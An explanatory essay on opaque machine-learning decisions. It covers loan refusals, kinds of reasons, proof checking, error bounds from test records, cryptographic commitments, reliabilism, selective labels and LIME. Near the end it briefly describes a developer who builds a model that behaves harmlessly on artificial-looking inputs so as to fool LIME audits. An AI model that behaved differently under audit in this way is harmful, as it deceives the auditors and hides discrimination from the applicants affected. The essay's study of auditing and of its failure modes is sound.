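# Opaque machine decisions: checking the outcome without knowing the reasons

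## What makes a machine's decision opaque, and three senses of "reason"

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote down. Practitioners call the result a model. Banks use models to decide who gets credit, tax offices to pick returns for inspection, and some courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Many of these models have good records, but often nobody, including the engineers who built the model, can say why a particular case came out as it did. This is usually called opacity.

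Opacity matters to anyone who relies on such a decision, because they may be able to check that it is correct without learning how the machine reached it. It also matters to the decision subject, the person the decision is about, who may want reasons and may be owed them. But "the reason for the decision" can mean several things, and conflating them causes much confusion.

### How a model arrives at a decision

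In an imaginary case, a woman applies to a bank for a loan, and the bank's software rejects her application within a second because a model has estimated her risk of default to be above the bank's limit. The bank built the model from its records of past loans.

Suppose to begin with that the model is a logistic regression, a simple kind that statisticians have used for decades. The program multiplies each fact about the applicant by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

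z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The x's are the facts, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability of default. In this example, the constant is −2.0, each late payment in the past year adds 0.5, an address in a certain district adds 0.9, and every £10,000 of income subtracts 0.4. The applicant has three late payments, lives in the district and earns £30,000. Her total is −2.0 + 1.5 + 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.8, which gives a default probability of about 31 per cent. The bank refuses everyone above 20 per cent, so it refuses her. Anyone with a calculator can work out why. With an address elsewhere her probability would have been about 15 per cent, and with no late payments about 9 per cent, so either change would have got her the loan.

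A training program, rather than a person, sets those weights. It starts from arbitrary values, computes p for past borrowers, compares the answers with what the borrowers did, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (de Laat, 2017) describes a common safeguard against a model that merely memorises its examples. The builders train on about four-fifths of the records, track the error on the remaining fifth, and stop when that error starts to rise.

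A neural network learns in much the same way but puts layers of intermediate units between the facts and the score. Each unit takes its own weighted sum, applies a fixed function to it and passes on the result, called its activation. With 200 facts about each applicant and two layers of 1,000 units, the model has about 1.2 million weights. The bank can print out all of them, but they will not explain the refusal.

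The network's weights are hard to interpret partly because there are so many, and partly because none of them gives the overall effect of a single fact. In the simple model, the weight of 0.5 applies only to late payments. In the network, late payments feed a thousand units, each of which combines them with 199 other facts, and the next layer combines the results. A late payment may raise one applicant's score a great deal and barely change another's. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, borrows an illustration from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a "mountain of computer tape", and its owner would have no idea how to find turbulence or temperature in it. Humphreys was writing about simulations, but a full list of weights is likewise complete but at the wrong level of description.

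In later work Humphreys used the term "representational opacity" for neural networks. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reports his view that the features a network constructs may stand for quantities with no clear meaning to scientists in the field. He also meant the term to cover how little anyone knows about the way a network builds its model in training. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates these matters into prediction opacity (of the finished function from facts to scores) and learning opacity (of the process that produced the function). The loan applicant's complaint is about prediction, though a better account of the learning would probably help with it.

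### Opaque to whom, and for what cause

Most philosophers start from Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of the "epistemically relevant elements of the process". So one model can be opaque to the applicant and less so to the engineer, and it can stop being opaque to the engineer after a year of research. Whether a process counts as opaque depends heavily on which elements are relevant, since nobody knows every detail of anything. Humphreys remarks that one mathematician may count a step as part of a theorem's justification while another finds it too trivial to need stating. He also defines a stronger kind of opacity, in which a process is essentially opaque to someone who, given their nature, could not know all its relevant elements. He thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to human beings.

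What would knowing all the elements involve? Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, split it into having access to the steps and being able to survey them, that is, to check them in a finite time. Someone who understands the basic circuits of a processor can survey a tiny program that prints a greeting, because she may take the working of each circuit as settled. A longer program defeats her even when she can read all of it. The printout of 1.2 million weights is a case of access without survey. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a far larger one, and Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) observes that at present neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to an output in real time. In ordinary words, then, a decision process is opaque to a person who does not know its relevant steps or cannot follow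 them. (Durán and Formanek go on to argue that a reliable process can deserve trust all the same.)

Durán and Formanek also replace Humphreys's "elements of the process" with "steps of the justification". The change is harmless for a proof, because the steps that lead to the conclusion also justify it, but not for a trained network. Multiplying an activation by a weight is a step in producing the score, but it is hard to see as a premise in an argument for refusing a loan. One could in principle trace everything that produced the refusal and still find nothing that justifies it.

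People may not know the steps of a decision for several causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. One cause is secrecy. In *Through A Glass, Darkly*, Chesterman (2020) describes the case of Eric Loomis, who was arrested in Wisconsin in 2013 after a drive-by shooting and pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a stolen vehicle. Before sentencing, the court ordered a risk assessment by COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from one to ten on how likely they are to reoffend. The company behind it treats the method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the program had reached his scores. The judge cited those scores in support of a six-year prison sentence. A court order can overcome secrecy, and an expert witness can make up for a lack of expertise. But Chesterman holds that some deep-learning systems are "naturally" opaque, so that neither remedy works.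 The programmers of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had its code and ample expertise but could not explain how it came by its strategies.

Chesterman's division resembles an earlier one by Jenna Burrell, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) restates as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch. The mismatch is between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and the way people reason and give meaning to things.

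*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) names the size of the training data and the number of units, weights and connections as sources of opacity in practice, perhaps insurmountable. But size alone does not make a process opaque in the sense that troubles the loan applicant. The payroll of a firm with 100,000 employees contains more arithmetic than anyone would check by hand, yet a clerk can explain any single payslip as hours times rate less tax. The network's score has no such short explanation, because the model formed its own patterns from the data and nobody laid them out in terms that people use. The paper treats this as a source of opacity in principle as well as in practice.

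In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) objects that accounts following Humphreys attribute opacity to the person's limitations, while some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from those limitations. This is a fair objection about causes, but it does not refute the relational definition, since opacity can be a relation between a person and a system even when the system's features cause it.

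Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks knowledge. Under shallow opacity, the decision subject does not know how the system reached its output, but the institution knows or could find out. His example is a bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided", which he regards as an exercise of power. Under standard opacity, the experts do not know either. Müller is inconsistent about whether they could find out. In one place he describes a limit on what they can know even after research, and in another he says an expert analyst can overcome it. No expert could ever remove deep opacity. His argument for this third kind concerns data and privacy, not the inside of a network. Nobody can say what someone might one day infer from the applicant's bank records, because that depends on methods that do not exist yet and on what other data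 someone may combine with hers. Shallow and standard opacity are the kinds relevant to the refusal itself.

### Four questions about one refusal

Suppose the bank's model is now the network, and the applicant asks why the bank turned her down. Her request raises at least four questions.

When a lender's model refuses an applicant a loan, one question is whether the refusal was correct, meaning that she would have failed to repay. Another is whether the model is reliable, which depends on its record over many applicants. A correct refusal and a reliable model don't always go together, since a model that is right nineteen times in twenty may be wrong about her, and a bad model may happen to be right. Outcome verification means checking her case, or the model's record, without any account of how the model reached its scores. It can provide evidence about correctness and reliability, but it does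 not reveal what inside the model caused this particular refusal. Even a full account of the cause would leave open whether it is a good ground for refusing anyone a loan.

People who ask "why?" usually want the last of these. Müller writes that we are then looking for a justification in terms of reasons, not just a causal explanation.

### Justifying, operative and stated reasons

Philosophers of action have long distinguished the reasons that favour an action from the reasons that move someone to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* calls these normative and motivating reasons and illustrates them with a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity favours it, but a government might introduce it because some ministers own stock in a maker of low-sugar drinks and stand to profit.

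Slightly different terms are useful for machines. A justifying reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of a decision. An operative reason is a consideration that produced the decision, which for a machine means a feature of the case that drove the output. A stated reason is what the decider, or a method of explanation, gives as the reason. In the loan case, heavy debts would be a justifying reason for refusal. The operative reasons are whatever entries in the applicant's record pushed her score over 20 per cent. The stated reason is the one given in the bank's letter.

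A decision usually has more than one operative reason. In the small worked example, the late payments and the address were both needed to put her over the limit, so a letter that named only one would have given her only part of the explanation. An operative reason can also be false. If a clerk typed 3 when the true number of late payments was 0, the 3 still affected the score, even though there were no late payments to justify the decision.

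A decision can be right for the wrong reason. Suppose the applicant is about to lose her job and would not have repaid. The model doesn't have this information and rejects her because her address takes her over the limit, so the bank avoids a bad loan by luck. Some lenders would call the address a good reason if people in that district default more often, and any stable predictor does count for something to a lender who cares only about total losses. But predictive value does not settle whether a feature justifies a decision. De Laat contrasts diners' ratings of a restaurant's food, which score the food itself, with someone's credit-card history, which only serves to predict whether they will repay. A mere predictor may stand in for something a lender has no business using, as in redlining, where lenders shut out whole neighbourhoods and neighbourhood was correlated with race. Chesterman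 similarly argues that nobody would tolerate a judge who gave people of one race longer sentences, even if statistics favoured doing so.

A decision can also be wrong despite a good reason. Suppose the late payments alone are now enough to cause the refusal. They do count in favour of refusing, but her employer, who had been paying wages late, now pays on time, and she would have repaid in full. The late payments were what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a pro tanto reason, which favours an action to some extent but can be outweighed by other considerations. Here, the data did not include the consideration that outweighed it. Derek Parfit gives a similar human example. A man who jumps into a canal without noticing that it is frozen had a reason not to jump, but it could not motivate him because he did not know about it.

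A decision can also be right but falsely explained. Suppose the applicant has heavy debts, her score was based mainly on them, and she would have defaulted. The bank writes to her that she has not been in her job long enough. The decision and the process that produced it are sound, but the false explanation may harm her. She may stay in her job for two years, leave her debts as they are, apply again and be refused again.

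An explanation is faithful when its stated reasons match the operative ones. A stated reason that makes a decision look justified but did not produce it is a rationalisation, even if nobody lied. The letter about her job is an example. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that current explanation methods commonly involve two distinct systems, the model that produces the output and a further algorithm that explains it. Explanations constructed after the decision are called post-hoc explanations, and they may or may not be faithful. Faithfulness does not make a decision any better. "We refused you because of where you live" could be an entirely faithful account of an indefensible refusal, and a reader who judges explanations by how reasonable they sound will tend to prefer the rationalisation.

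### The thin sense in which a machine has reasons

None of this requires the model to hold beliefs or to regard late payments as a mark against anyone. *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* separates the reasons why something happens from the reasons for which an agent acts. If someone misses a lecture because he overslept, oversleeping is the reason why he missed it, but he did not act on it. If he sees his doctor because he keeps oversleeping, then oversleeping is a reason for which he acts. A model's operative reasons are reasons why its decision came out as it did. Whether a machine could ever act for reasons in the full moral sense is a separate question.

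Graff (2025) objects even to the thin usage, arguing in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that a reason explanation must either show a decision in a favourable light from the decider's point of view or rest on attitudes about what counts in favour of what. He thinks black-box models supply neither. He prefers the term "causal explanations", and fears that talk of a model's reasons will lead users to expect too much of it and rely on it too heavily. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) leaves open whether explanations of AI should follow the pattern of human motivating reasons. Graff's warning about the word is sound, because the loan model's operative reasons are causes. Calling them reasons adds only that one can check whether they match the considerations that would justify a refusal.

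## What can be verified without knowing the reasons

Someone who cannot follow a model's steps can still check it in several ways. Some answers, such as proofs, contain everything needed to check them. When an answer doesn't, the person can look at the model's record over many cases. They can also ask for evidence that the institution ran the model it claims to have run, on the data it claims to have used. People use the word "verified" for all of these checks, although a model can pass one and fail another.

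### Answers that carry their own check

Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone given 89 and 97 can multiply them to check the answer, whether it came from a clever algorithm or a lucky guess. In principle, a mathematical proof can also be checked without knowing how it was found, since everything that supports the theorem is supposed to be on the page. In practice, long proofs are hard to read and experts miss mistakes, so mathematicians have turned to software that checks proofs.

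Such software needs a strict definition of proof. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the one that David Hilbert formulated about a century ago. A proof is a list of formal statements that ends with the theorem. Each statement is either an axiom of logic or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". A program can check the list line by line without understanding the subject. Lean, a proof checker that many mathematicians use, has a different logical basis but works on the same principle. Its small core program checks each elementary step by the same rules, whether a language model or a professor wrote the proof.

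In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Waves can focus very sharply for an instant, and the conjecture is that they focus far less sharply at a typical moment than at the worst one. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and completed a Lean version the next day. The key to the proof is a new auxiliary partial differential equation.

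The proof shows why the theorem is true, through the equation and what follows from it. The reasons the model produced this proof rather than another, or none, lie in its weights and activations, but nobody needs them to accept the theorem. The theorem would stand even if a researcher found that the model had hit on the equation through some irrelevant resemblance to a text in its training data. Readers can check the justifying reasons on the page without knowing the operative reasons inside the model. A loan refusal, by contrast, is a single word with no justification to check.

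Mathematicians often want to understand a proof as well as know that it is correct. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) discusses another OpenAI proof, which settled a question he had left open in 2016 about how fast the chance of winning falls when players who share entangled particles must play many copies of a game at once. He presumed that the proof was correct because there was a Lean version, and thought he might check the calculations in an afternoon. He still could not see why anyone would have tried that approach, or what else it might prove. The reasoning document that OpenAI supplied did not help, because it went from the problem to the central construction in one step. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts in the October release, the local smoothing proof among them, as "raw research data",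 and the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

Checking can also succeed where no person could understand the whole proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into some 13 million lines of checkable code. No person could survey that much code in Durán and Formanek's sense. The startup Axiom Math then did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages that no one had fully understood. In the process, it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. The machine check is better evidence of correctness than the expert reading it replaced.

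Lean establishes that a proof proves a certain formal sentence, but a person must still read that sentence and judge whether it expresses the intended claim. Mistakes are easy to make. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook can turn into a different and much easier claim. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports complete Lean certificates for 42 per cent of them, but four days after the release nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A check can also cover less than the paper around it. *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) describes a December release in which the Lean proof concerns a single exotic four-dimensional sphere, enough to refute a famous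 conjecture, while the accompanying manuscripts argue that there are infinitely many. Still, the human share of the work is small, since a statement with its definitions may run to a page or two where the proof runs to thousands.

Outside mathematics, people can often check only part of an answer by examining the answer itself. A dispatcher can confirm that a computer's delivery route reaches every address before noon, but not that it is the shortest possible route. Most decisions about people can't be checked this way at all, so anyone who wants to test them has to wait for the outcomes and count how often the decisions were right.

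### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a tester puts n cases to a model and it gets every one right. Let p be the unknown probability that it fails on any given case. If the cases are independent, the probability of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes, so the tester asks how large p could be before a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

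(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. By this rule, 3,000 tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. A claim of fewer than one failure in a million needs about three million such tests, which would take more than eight years at a thousand a day.

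The 5 per cent means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a run with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 3/n, which would depend on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.16 per cent for 3,000 tests. If a model errs often, the usual margin of error applies. With 150 errors in 3,000 cases, for example, the tester can put the error rate between about 4.2 and 5.8 per cent.

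This calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If someone creates 3,000 tests by rewording 100 questions thirty times each, and the wording hardly affects whether the model succeeds, she has in effect run 100 tests, and the bound is 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the model and its settings stay the same, and that the test cases come from the same population as the cases the model will handle in use. Strictly, tests run before an update to the model no longer count. The tester must also be able to recognise failures. If she notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

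A model's track record also covers only cases other than the one being decided. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that measuring predictive performance requires the true answers, which nobody has at the moment of decision. The bank uses a model because it doesn't yet know whether the applicant will repay.

### Whether the declared model was really run

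A record belongs to a particular model, and the applicant can't see which model the bank used on her. An employee might have overridden it, or the bank might have switched to a harsher version for her district. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues, 2017) describes how an institution could rule this out without publishing its model. The paper's goal is what it calls procedural regularity, which roughly means that the institution fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone. Publishing the source code would not establish this, because readers couldn't tell whether the institution had actually run that code.

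Their proposal combines two cryptographic tools. One is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Before it takes any applications, the bank computes

c = H(M, r)

where M is the file containing the model and its 20 per cent limit, r is a long random number, and H is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. The bank publishes c. Nobody can work back from c to the model, and the bank cannot later find a different model that gives the same c.

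The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. After refusing the applicant, the bank proves to her that it knows an M and an r such that H(M, r) = c, and that M gives "refuse" for her record. She learns that the committed model produced the refusal, but not what its weights are.

The bank can prove that a computation took place without showing it. In a common design, software rewrites the run as a long list of arithmetic equations, one for each addition or multiplication, and encodes the intermediate numbers as polynomials. The bank commits to these polynomials, and the verifier checks the equations at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and there are 10³⁸ points to choose from, a false computation passes the check with a probability of about one in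 10³².

The main drawback is that constructing the proof takes far more computing time than running the model. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights, and the proof was under 200 kilobytes. Such proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so engineers usually have to round the model's numbers first. The bank then has to use the rounded model on its customers too, because the proof doesn't apply to the slightly different original.

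A proof of this kind covers only the computation, so it is not evidence that the model is good or that the data are correct. A model that refused everyone born on a Tuesday would pass, and so would a run on wrong data, such as the clerk's mistyped late payments. In the case of Eric Loomis, the technique could have shown that COMPAS scored every defendant by the same formula without revealing the formula, but it could not have shown that the scores predicted anything.

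A commitment does, however, strengthen the evidence from track records. The 3/n bound assumes that the model in use is the one the tester examined. A commitment lets her check that assumption, although it can't ensure that the applicants or the economy stay the same.

### Computational reliabilism

So far the question has been what outsiders can check. Whether passing such checks makes it reasonable to believe an opaque machine's output is a further question, and Durán and Formanek answer it with a position they call computational reliabilism. They had computer simulations in mind but thought much of the argument would carry over to other uses of computers. It runs roughly as follows:

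1. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs instead of false ones.
2. A computation can be such a process.
3. People can find out that a computation is reliable from evidence outside it, without surveying its steps.
4. They must also be able to give reasons for trusting the methods that supplied this evidence.
5. For some opaque computations, people have such evidence and such reasons.

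It follows that people can be justified in believing what some opaque computations produce.

The opening premise comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compares a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. If a good machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine was luck. In Goldman's theory the process must be reliable, but the believer need not know that it is. Durán and Formanek think this fails to explain why scientists work so hard to test their methods, so they add the fourth premise. If a simulation of segregated neighbourhoods starts from random positions and its random number generator is faulty, the results are worthless, however good the rest of the simulation is. Durán and Formanek concede that they cannot say where these checks on checks should end.

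"Grounds for Trust" lists four kinds of evidence of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Verification here means checking that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation means checking that the results fit the world. Robustness analysis looks for results that survive a change of model. The paper's example compares two quite different simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the second had 5 to 10 per cent more of the population falling ill.

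Some of this evidence is weaker when the computation is a trained model. An epidemic simulation starts from written equations, so programmers can verify the code against them. A neural network that predicts default from a borrower's debts has no such equations, so nearly all the evidence for it must come from validation. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if they were trained on the same records, because they may share the same mistakes.

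In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) adapts the theory to machine learning and sorts the indicators of reliability into three types. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, the handling of data and errors, and tolerance of new conditions. The second is whether the model's categories and inputs fit established knowledge of the subject. The third is how communities come to accept or reject a system, such as through debate and replication. Indicators can also count against a system. Durán cites the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses after inadequate testing. Its operators had neither clear error messages nor the training to respond to them.

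Durán argues that accuracy is not enough, using the example of a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. Its AUC was 0.954, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen criminal's photograph higher than a randomly chosen non-criminal's. Durán misreads this figure as meaning that about 95 per cent of the classifications were right. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that it had not just memorised the photographs. Durán concludes that, however accurate the network was, they had no justification for believing anyone a criminal from facial traits, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances that the network did not take into account.

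The phrase "however accurate" is hard to reconcile with Durán's own definition of a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. If the network kept picking out convicted people among strangers year after year, a reliabilist would have to say that its outputs justify belief, odd as that would be. The example better illustrates the limits of a test score as evidence. A high score on 1,850 photographs is weak evidence of how the network would perform on strangers, and weaker still when nothing known about faces or crime suggests that the pattern would hold elsewhere. Durán doubts in a footnote that the network would be as accurate on a larger and more varied set of photographs. On this reading, fit with established knowledge matters because it helps show whether an algorithm's past accuracy will carry over to new cases.

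"Most of the time" is also too low a standard for many purposes, since a model that is right 51 times in 100 would meet it. The restatement by Ferrario and colleagues improves on this by treating reliability as a matter of degree and relative to a task, with the acceptable errors depending on the field.

### Medicine's unexplained treatments

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, reaches a similar conclusion from medical practice. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain. They have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors prescribe both drugs because patients who take them do better. London adds that medical theories about mechanisms have often been incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation is a poor substitute for testing results. He concludes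 that it would be a mistake to prefer an explainable diagnostic model to a more accurate opaque one, provided that regulators confine each model to tasks for which it has been validated.

A treatment can have a convincing explanation and still kill patients. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with sudden death, so doctors gave patients drugs that suppress them. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported in 1991, 755 patients took one of two such drugs and 743 took a placebo. In about ten months, 63 of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of those on the placebo, even though the drugs did suppress the irregular beats.

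But a randomised trial measures what happens to patients when doctors use a treatment, whereas developers usually validate a model on stored cases whose answers are already known. This shows that the model predicts well, but not that patients do better when doctors consult it. Ferrario and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies in which people working with an AI system did no better, on average, than whichever did better alone, and did worse on prediction tasks. So the record that matters to a patient may be that of the doctor and the model together.

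A tablet will contain the same molecule next year, but a developer may retrain a model every month. London's argument therefore supports opaque models that have been through something like a drug trial and have not changed since, which excludes many models in use.

### Which cases is the record about?

Suppose that 15 per cent of the bank's past borrowers whom the model put at a 15 per cent risk did default. Among the self-employed borrowers in that group, 30 per cent defaulted, and among the self-employed under 25, 10 per cent did. A self-employed woman of 23 whom the model puts at the same risk belongs to all three groups, and it is unclear which figure to use as evidence about her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It affects computational reliabilism directly, because a process is reliable only over some range of cases and the theory does not specify the range. A narrower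 class resembles her more closely but contains fewer past cases, and a class that contains only her has none.

An average can also hide a higher error rate in one group. If 2 per cent of 3,000 error-free tests involved self-employed applicants, the model has passed only 60 tests on that group, and the upper bound on its error rate for them is 5 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent overall.

The best reply is to make narrower claims. A regulator licenses a drug for a particular condition and kind of patient. A lender could likewise report its model's record separately for each group that might differ, with enough cases in each. Ferrario and colleagues include such separate figures among their indicators of reliability. This deals with much of the problem, though not with the complaint that a group's record is no answer to an individual. It also works only for the groups that somebody thought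 to examine. An auditor who knew that the model relied on how regular an applicant's pay dates were would know to test the self-employed. Without any idea of the model's reasons, she has to guess from general knowledge which groups to test.

### When conditions change

Durán uses IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, as an example of reliability that is only local. The program had some success in the United States, though he notes reports that IBM exaggerated that success. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis. Agreement with local doctors doesn't prove that the program was right, but its American record was evidently a poor guide to how well it would agree with doctors elsewhere. A model can also become less reliable in the place it was built for as conditions gradually change.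 For example, a lending model trained during years of low unemployment will be applied to different borrowers in a recession. If it relies on a feature that was associated with the right answer only in the old data, it may pass every test and then fail on new cases.

Computational reliabilism treats a system's past record only as evidence of its reliability, which Durán defines as a propensity to produce true outputs over an appropriate range of cases. Tests on deliberately different data can widen the range of cases the record covers, and Ferrario and colleagues add continued monitoring and conditions under which staff must stop using the system. London can point out that drugs can also stop working, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, and that doctors cope by watching for it.

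Monitoring works better when outcomes arrive quickly. Suppose a model's failure rate jumps from 0.1 to 1 per cent. It takes about 300 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure, and several more failures to be confident that the rate has risen. This may take a week for a program that reads X-rays if a radiologist also reads them the same day. For a lender, a bad loan can take a year or two to become apparent, and by then the bank may have made thousands more loans.

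### Outcomes that nobody sees

The hardest difficulty to overcome is that a decision can prevent anyone from getting the evidence needed to check it. When a bank refuses an applicant a loan, it never finds out whether she would have repaid it. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for loans, the bank lends to 700 of them, and 35 of the 700 default. The default rate among borrowers is 5 per cent, but nobody knows how many of the 300 refused applicants would have defaulted. If a correct decision means lending to someone who repaid or refusing someone who would not have, the share of correct decisions lies anywhere between 66.5 per cent, if all 300 would have repaid, and 96.5 per cent, if none would. More applicants of the same kind would not narrow that range. Retraining may make the problem worse, because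 the new model learns only from people the old one accepted.

Refusals are also wrong more often than it may appear. The applicant in the first worked example had an estimated risk of 31 per cent, so if the estimate is accurate, more than two-thirds of applicants like her would have repaid. The bank refuses them all because one default costs it more than several good loans earn. It therefore needs to know whether its probabilities for refused applicants are right, and the direct way to find out is to lend to some of them. If the model puts the average risk among refused applicants at 35 per cent, and the bank lends to 180 of them at random, about 63 should default. A result near that would place the true rate between roughly 28 and 42 per cent. This is in effect a clinical trial, and it fits London's argument well. Researchers also can't observe what would have happened to a patient without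 the drug, so they compare randomly chosen groups.

Where random lending is too expensive, an auditor can sometimes use differences in how lenient human decision-makers are. Lakkaraju and colleagues start with the most lenient, because their decisions leave the fewest outcomes unknown. Suppose applicants are assigned to loan officers more or less at random, and one officer accepts 90 per cent of them and another 70 per cent. The auditor takes the lenient officer's borrowers, whose outcomes are known, and removes those the model rates riskiest until only 70 per cent of that officer's applicants remain. She can then compare their default rate with that of the strict officer's borrowers. This compares the model with people fairly, but the auditor still can't tell whether the 10 per cent whom even the lenient officer rejected would have repaid.

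Some institutions cannot check all their decisions against outcomes. A court cannot release defendants at random to see who offends again, and if every judge detains people with a certain kind of record, nobody can observe whether those people would have offended again if released. Any estimate of how many of them the court detained needlessly then depends on the assumption that they resemble the people it released.

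## Explaining a model's decision by outside methods

Knowing what a model responds to would help an auditor choose which groups of people to test it on. Researchers have devised many methods for finding this out, and most don't rely on the model's own explanations.

When a bank's model refuses an application, a good explanation gives the reasons that produced the decision, in a form that the applicant can understand and someone other than the bank can check. These aims conflict. A printout of every multiplication behind the refusal is faithful, but nobody can follow it. "Your late payments counted against you" is easy to follow, but it omits that the applicant's address also counted, and she can't check it unless the bank lets her run altered applications through the model. Whoever writes a short explanation has to choose what to leave out.

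### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, a popular method that requires running the model but not access to its weights, in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). LIME relies on the idea that a very complicated network may still behave simply for people who closely resemble one applicant, much as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight.

LIME makes altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the model on each and notes the scores. It gives more weight to the copies that resemble her most, and then fits a linear model g to the scores by minimising

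Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

where z is a copy, f(z) is the network's score for it and π(z) is its weight. A further penalty keeps the number of features in g small. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

Suppose the bank's network scores the applicant at 31 per cent, and LIME varies only her late payments and her address:

| Late payments | Address | Network's score | Weight | Linear model's score |
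|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | In the district | 31% | 1 | 29% |
| None | In the district | 12% | 0.5 | 16% |
| Three | Elsewhere | 14% | 0.5 | 18% |
| None | Elsewhere | 13% | 0.25 | 5% |

The best-fitting linear model starts at 5 per cent, adds 13 points for the late payments and adds 11 for the address. This is a plausible but misleading account of how the network reached the refusal. Three late payments raise the score by 19 points for someone in the district, but by only one point, from 13 to 14 per cent, for someone who lives elsewhere. The network penalises late payments almost only when they come from people in that district, which an auditor looking for redlining would want to know. A linear model can't represent this interaction, so LIME spreads the joint effect over both features.

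The coefficients also depend on the weights, which somebody has to choose. If the last copy has a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.25, the late payments add 18.5 points and the address 16.5, and the linear model gives the last copy a default probability of about minus 4 per cent. Neither weight is the correct one. In real use, with 200 facts about each applicant, LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs can produce different explanations.

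Many of these copies resemble no real person. One might be a 23-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, cite work showing that a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but applies a harmless rule to records that look artificial. LIME mostly receives outputs from the harmless rule, so its explanation describes that rule.

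### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

When a model rejects a loan application, a counterfactual explanation describes a change to the applicant's record that would have led the model to approve the loan. Anyone who can run the model can easily check the explanation by making the change and looking at the result. The explanation can also be exactly true, since it concerns only one altered case.

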